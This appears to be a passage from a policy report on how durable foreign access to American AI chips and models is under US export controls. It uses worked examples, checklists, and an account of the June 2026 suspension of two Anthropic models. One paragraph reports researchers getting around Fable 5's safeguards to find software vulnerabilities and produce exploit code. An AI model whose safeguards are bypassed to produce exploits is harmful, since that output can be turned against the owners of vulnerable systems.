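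A senator can delay the confirmation of a nominee to run BIS or one of its offices by placing a hold, which is a refusal to let the Senate act quickly. Republicans weakened holds in the fall of 2025 by changing Senate practice so that senators can confirm dozens of lower-level nominees in one series of votes. No hold appears to have changed a country's access to AI chips.

Congress also sets BIS's budget, which rose from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in 2026. A larger budget can pay for inspectors and faster licensing. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity, and a ban on spending to process licenses to export Blackwell chips to China would have much the same effect as a ban on the sales, though Congress would normally have to renew it every year.

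### Steadiness and its costs

The main argument for a statute is that exporters and foreign governments cannot remove it through private negotiation. If the Blackwell ban becomes law, Chinese negotiators will know that the President cannot offer those chips in return for rare earths. This would reassure members of Congress who fear such a trade, but it would also rule out a concession the United States might someday want to make.

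The December package would do little to make access steadier for anyone else. A Saudi buyer would still depend on BIS's licensing decisions, and BIS could still add India to the five-country list. Mast promised faster exports to allies when he introduced his bill, but the measures Faisal describes are all restrictions.

Arms sales law shows how Congress could set country tiers itself. Sales to NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have a 15-day waiting period, half the usual one. The list covers Israel and Poland, a NATO member, although BIS put both in Tier 2 for chips. The executive branch can't remove a country from the list with a press release. But Congress has been slow to add countries. It added South Korea in 2008 and Israel in 2010, decades after both had become major buyers of American weapons.

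Technical limits become outdated much faster than lists of allies. In the 1990s the Clinton administration sorted countries into tiers for computer exports, and in 1997 Congress wrote part of the system into the annual defense act. Exporters had to give notice before sending a computer capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The President could raise the limit, but only 180 days after reporting to Congress.

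Two years later Apple released a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded the limit, and advertised it as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. Clinton had announced a higher limit in July 1999, but the waiting period delayed it until early 2000. Congress then cut the wait to 60 days. AI chips could exceed a limit within a single generation. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the TPP of its predecessor, the H100.

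A mistake in a statute is even harder to correct if the President has no power to change the rule. After China's army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned satellite exports to China but let the President waive the ban in the national interest. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton did so repeatedly. In 1998, after it emerged that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress placed commercial satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons, regardless of the buyer's country. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of American parts. Congress did not return the decision to the President until January 2013.

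The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban avoids that outcome. If Trump signs the bill in late December 2026, the ban could end around June 2028, when Blackwell chips will be well behind Nvidia's best. Congress would then have to extend the ban or leave those sales to the 30-day review. Under that review, the President would need only 34 senators to sustain a veto.

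## How to judge whether a country's chip access will last

The chip measures in the December 2026 defense bill would make some restrictions harder to lift, but they would not entitle any foreign buyer to chips. A government or company still has to judge how easily officials could withdraw an American offer or a promise to lift a restriction, how likely they are to do so, and how much it would lose if they did.

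### Six questions about an offer

1. Which legal instrument carries the access? An exemption lets a buyer order without asking anyone, but it protects only what ships before BIS amends it. A license can take months to get, but it names the buyer and the quantity, so officials have to act against that particular license to take it away. A statement that officials intend to approve something, like the one about MGX, gives the buyer neither.
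2. Who can withdraw it? The answer is often one official. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the November 2026 list after a single consultation.
3. How much notice would the buyer get? Past practice is the best guide, because grace periods are optional.
4. What grounds have officials stated? A data center can check whether it serves Chinese customers above 12 million TPP. It can't check whether its country presents an "unacceptable" risk of diversion.
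5. How much will have arrived before the policy could change? The delivery dates matter more than the total in the announcement.
6. What would the United States lose by withdrawing, and who in Washington would complain?

Nearly every offer of chip access seems to give the buyer little legal protection or advance notice, because BIS can reverse almost any of its decisions quickly. Offers differ much more in their stated grounds, delivery dates and value to the United States, so a buyer with limited time should compare those first.

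If access is still only a promise, the buyer should also ask how long chips took to arrive after similar promises. G42 waited about six months for its license, and the first known H200s reached China eight months after Trump announced the sales. A company that borrows money on the day of an announcement should plan for at least half a year without chips.

### The same order in four countries

Suppose a locally owned company in Switzerland, Malaysia, the UAE or China wanted 20,000 H100-equivalents, or about 316 million TPP. At $23,500 per H100, the chips would cost $470 million. Outside China, the company has no Chinese owner or customers.

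The company would first look up its country in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which lists the Country Groups. Switzerland is in A:1 through A:5. Malaysia is only in B, which includes most countries. China is in several D groups, including D:5. The UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026 and is now in A:5. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2023), the 2023 license requirement covered countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. The company can use this rule to determine whether the requirement covered its country in December 2024.

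| Country | December 2024 | 2025 rule as written | Late 2025 | After November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No license | License; presumption of approval within the country allocation | No license in practice, though the text required one | No license |
| Malaysia | No license | Same as Switzerland | No license in practice, though the text required one | License; no review policy in BIS's overview |
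| UAE | License; presumption of approval | Same as Switzerland | License; presumption of approval, no cap | No license for listed buyers; uncertain for others |
| China | License; presumption of denial | License; presumption of denial | License; presumption of denial | License; case-by-case review up to about the H200's level, presumption of denial above it |

Under the 2025 rule, the order would have used 40 percent of a Tier 2 country's basic allocation. The allocation would have covered the full orders of two such companies but only half the order of a third.

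The UAE's entry is uncertain because BIS had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement to control unlisted Emirati buyers, and it repealed that requirement in November. Neither the older requirements it restored nor the five-country list covers the UAE. Unless BIS carried the July restriction over separately, an unlisted Emirati company may now be able to buy chips freely, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. A careful supplier would ask BIS in writing before shipping.

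Five decisions produced these positions:

| Decision | Notice | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Four months | Stricter on paper for Switzerland, Malaysia and the UAE |
| End of enforcement, May 13, 2025 | None | Earlier position restored in practice for those three |
| License policy for China, January 15, 2026 | 38 days from Trump's announcement | Looser for China |
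| UAE rule, July 10, 2026 | None | Looser for listed Emirati buyers |
| November 2026 rule | Three days from filing | License for Malaysia; unenforced requirement repealed for Switzerland; uncertain for the UAE |

BIS put the UAE rule into force on the day it filed the document, four days before publication in the Federal Register, according to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026). That rule eased controls, but BIS could use the same procedure to tighten them without notice.

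The published terms for this order changed three times each for Switzerland and Malaysia, four times for the UAE and once for China. The terms BIS enforced changed much less often. They changed once each for Malaysia and China and at most once for an unlisted company in the UAE, and a Swiss company never needed a license that BIS would have enforced. The Malaysian company had three days to prepare for the one restriction that took effect, compared with the four months buyers had for the one that never did.

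China's count of one change depends on which chip the buyer chooses. A Chinese company could have tried to fill the order with about 133,000 of the weaker H20s, which needed no license in December 2024. It would then have lost access in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia, before officials reopened sales in July.

A country's group is a useful first check but a poor predictor of whether its chip access will last. When BIS imposed its license requirement, Malaysia was in no D group and Singapore was in A:6, among the closer partners. BIS applied the requirement to both by naming them in another part of the regulations.

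### What Washington can take back after delivery

Once 20,000 chips are running in Malaysia, BIS has no practical way to remove them. It can stop the next shipment, and it can require licenses for spare parts, upgrades and controlled software. Installed chips are therefore the safest part of any deal, but a country that can't buy new ones will slowly fall behind. If chip speed keeps doubling every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, then in three years about 4,700 of the newest chips will match those 20,000.

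BIS can also restrict how a company uses chips it already has, as it did in November 2026 for data centers with large Chinese customers. The permission it gave in May 2026 to keep running unlicensed chips can end at any time, so a buyer should keep proof that each shipment was lawful when it arrived.

Losing chip access costs a company the most when it happens halfway through construction. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rates, a 20,000-GPU cluster would cost $600 million to $1 billion and need 26 to 36 megawatts. If a license requirement took effect after 10,000 chips had arrived, the company would still owe money on a building and a power connection sized for 20,000. It can limit the damage by building in stages and starting each one only if revenue from the chips already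 installed can cover the cost of what it has built so far. This costs more than building everything at once, but a buyer in a country like Malaysia has good reason to pay the difference.

Rented computing power gives the customer much less protection, because the supplier keeps the chips and can end the service remotely.

### Two AI models withdrawn for eighteen days

Access to AI models that a developer runs on its own servers can end within hours. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in defensive cybersecurity.

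Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to block all foreign nationals from using both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

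Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it produced code showing how to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's version, in which David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic responded that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities.

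Commerce restored access selectively. On June 26 it cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists commitments to the government, including early access to future models and computing power for joint research. Foreign customers could not have sped this up because the talks were between the US government and the supplier.

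The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which Just Security says it had sent fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries while restricting foreign nationals from everywhere. Users also received only the models' answers, not their weights, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A weak legal basis may not protect buyers, because a short withdrawal of access can end before a court rules on it.

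Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as direct customers because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the order applied to the model's supplier. Renting the same model through two platforms would therefore not have helped. A model from another developer would have worked as a backup, and so would one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

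In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans should not read the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He is probably right about the intention, since American customers lost the models too. A bank in Paris lost the service whatever the motive, but the motive affects which backup makes sense. Switching to another American developer protects a customer against a security scare about one product but does little against a political dispute between governments.

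### How buyers and governments have responded

National computing programs are the most visible response to uncertain chip access. The EU wants to mobilize €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Japan is funding selected models and computers as a fallback, and India supports models for its own languages. It is hard to say how much of this spending was caused by uncertain access, because governments also want growth, better public services and national prestige, and might have funded many of these projects anyway.

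The programs offer little protection against American export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in which about 70 percent of tracked projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The European gigafactories alone would need 400,000 to 500,000 processors, which the EU would have to import. A publicly owned data center can end a government's reliance on an American cloud company but make it more dependent on BIS for access to the next generation of chips.

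Satellite navigation offers stronger evidence that governments build alternatives when access is insecure. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then funded Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to drive this spending. That possibility was surely a large part of the reason, although governments also wanted the contracts for their own industries. The example is less encouraging for a country that wants its own chips, because chips, unlike navigation satellites, need replacing every two or three years to keep up with a competitor.

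A cheaper hedge is to run models with published weights on domestic computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services. Such models are now good enough to be useful. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Reports that month suggested that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open models as well. A government that wants this hedge should download the weights while it lawfully can and keep enough chips to run them.

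There is much less evidence that customers are turning to Chinese suppliers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote after the June withdrawal that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic sources of AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* more cautiously says that countries may turn to Chinese products. Neither gives sales figures linking a change of supplier to the withdrawal. The claim is plausible for models, which a customer can download in a day, but much less plausible for chips while Huawei can make only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes.

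China is the clearest case of a government turning down American chips. But Beijing also had its own chipmakers to protect, so unreliable supply alone doesn't explain its limits on H200 imports.

Evidence on contracts is mostly legal advice, because companies rarely publish the terms they negotiate. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might need controls to stop foreign employees, or automated systems, from sending requests to a restricted model. Such controls protect a company from breaking the law but don't keep the service running. A chip buyer could bargain for more useful terms: payment on delivery, a refund if BIS refuses or revokes a license, and a stock of spare parts on site. Suppliers may resist these terms while chips are scarce, and no contract can make a supplier ship what BIS has forbidden.

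Early buying has a clearer link to expected controls, because companies have an obvious motive to buy before the controls take effect. BIS and Anthropic have both warned of Chinese stockpiling, but public sources don't show how many chips companies bought early. Early buying may explain part of Malaysia's surge in imports, along with construction and diversion.

The first reactions to the November 2026 rule were fairly restrained. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for guidance and support for Malaysian companies. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) expected damage to the region's reputation and AI plans. These forecasts are from the first week, and the effect on investment will take much longer to measure.

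### Whether commercial interest keeps access steady

On a more optimistic reading, American companies want to sell, so restrictions on friendly buyers rarely last. The example of the Swiss company supports this reading, since BIS would not have stopped its order at any point. The administration also withdrew its draft of a new worldwide license requirement in March 2026, after fifteen days.

Officials have reversed themselves quickly when a restriction hurt an American company. Nvidia got an assurance about H20 licenses 96 days after the letter that stopped the sales. Anthropic's models were unavailable for eighteen days, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government wanted a quick resolution because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign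 customers is expensive.

But those interests didn't prevent either restriction. Nvidia expected billions of dollars in charges from the H20 letter, and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users for the product that Commerce shut down. Two cases are also too few to show how long an interruption normally lasts, especially since both ended partly because the supplier offered the government something.

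Malaysia is the strongest evidence that American investment doesn't secure chip access for a whole country. BIS imposed a license requirement there even though large American companies had invested heavily. It then exempted buyers headquartered in the United States, so the investment led to steadier access only for the investors.

Promises to invest in the United States haven't reliably secured chip access either. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge and still did not get the status the UAE received. Money already spent protects access even less, because the United States keeps a finished data center in Texas whether or not it ships the next chips to Riyadh. A foreign investor has more leverage if it releases its money in stages, each after a delivery of chips.

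A single local buyer has very little leverage. The $470 million order equals less than half a percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for one quarter. The buyer can improve its position by leasing part of its capacity to an American customer, as Humain reportedly plans to do. In Malaysia, this might even remove the need for a license on those chips because, according to Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers American end users as well as American buyers. The buyer would have to confirm that its tenant counts as the end user, and it would give up much of the computing power it wanted for itself.
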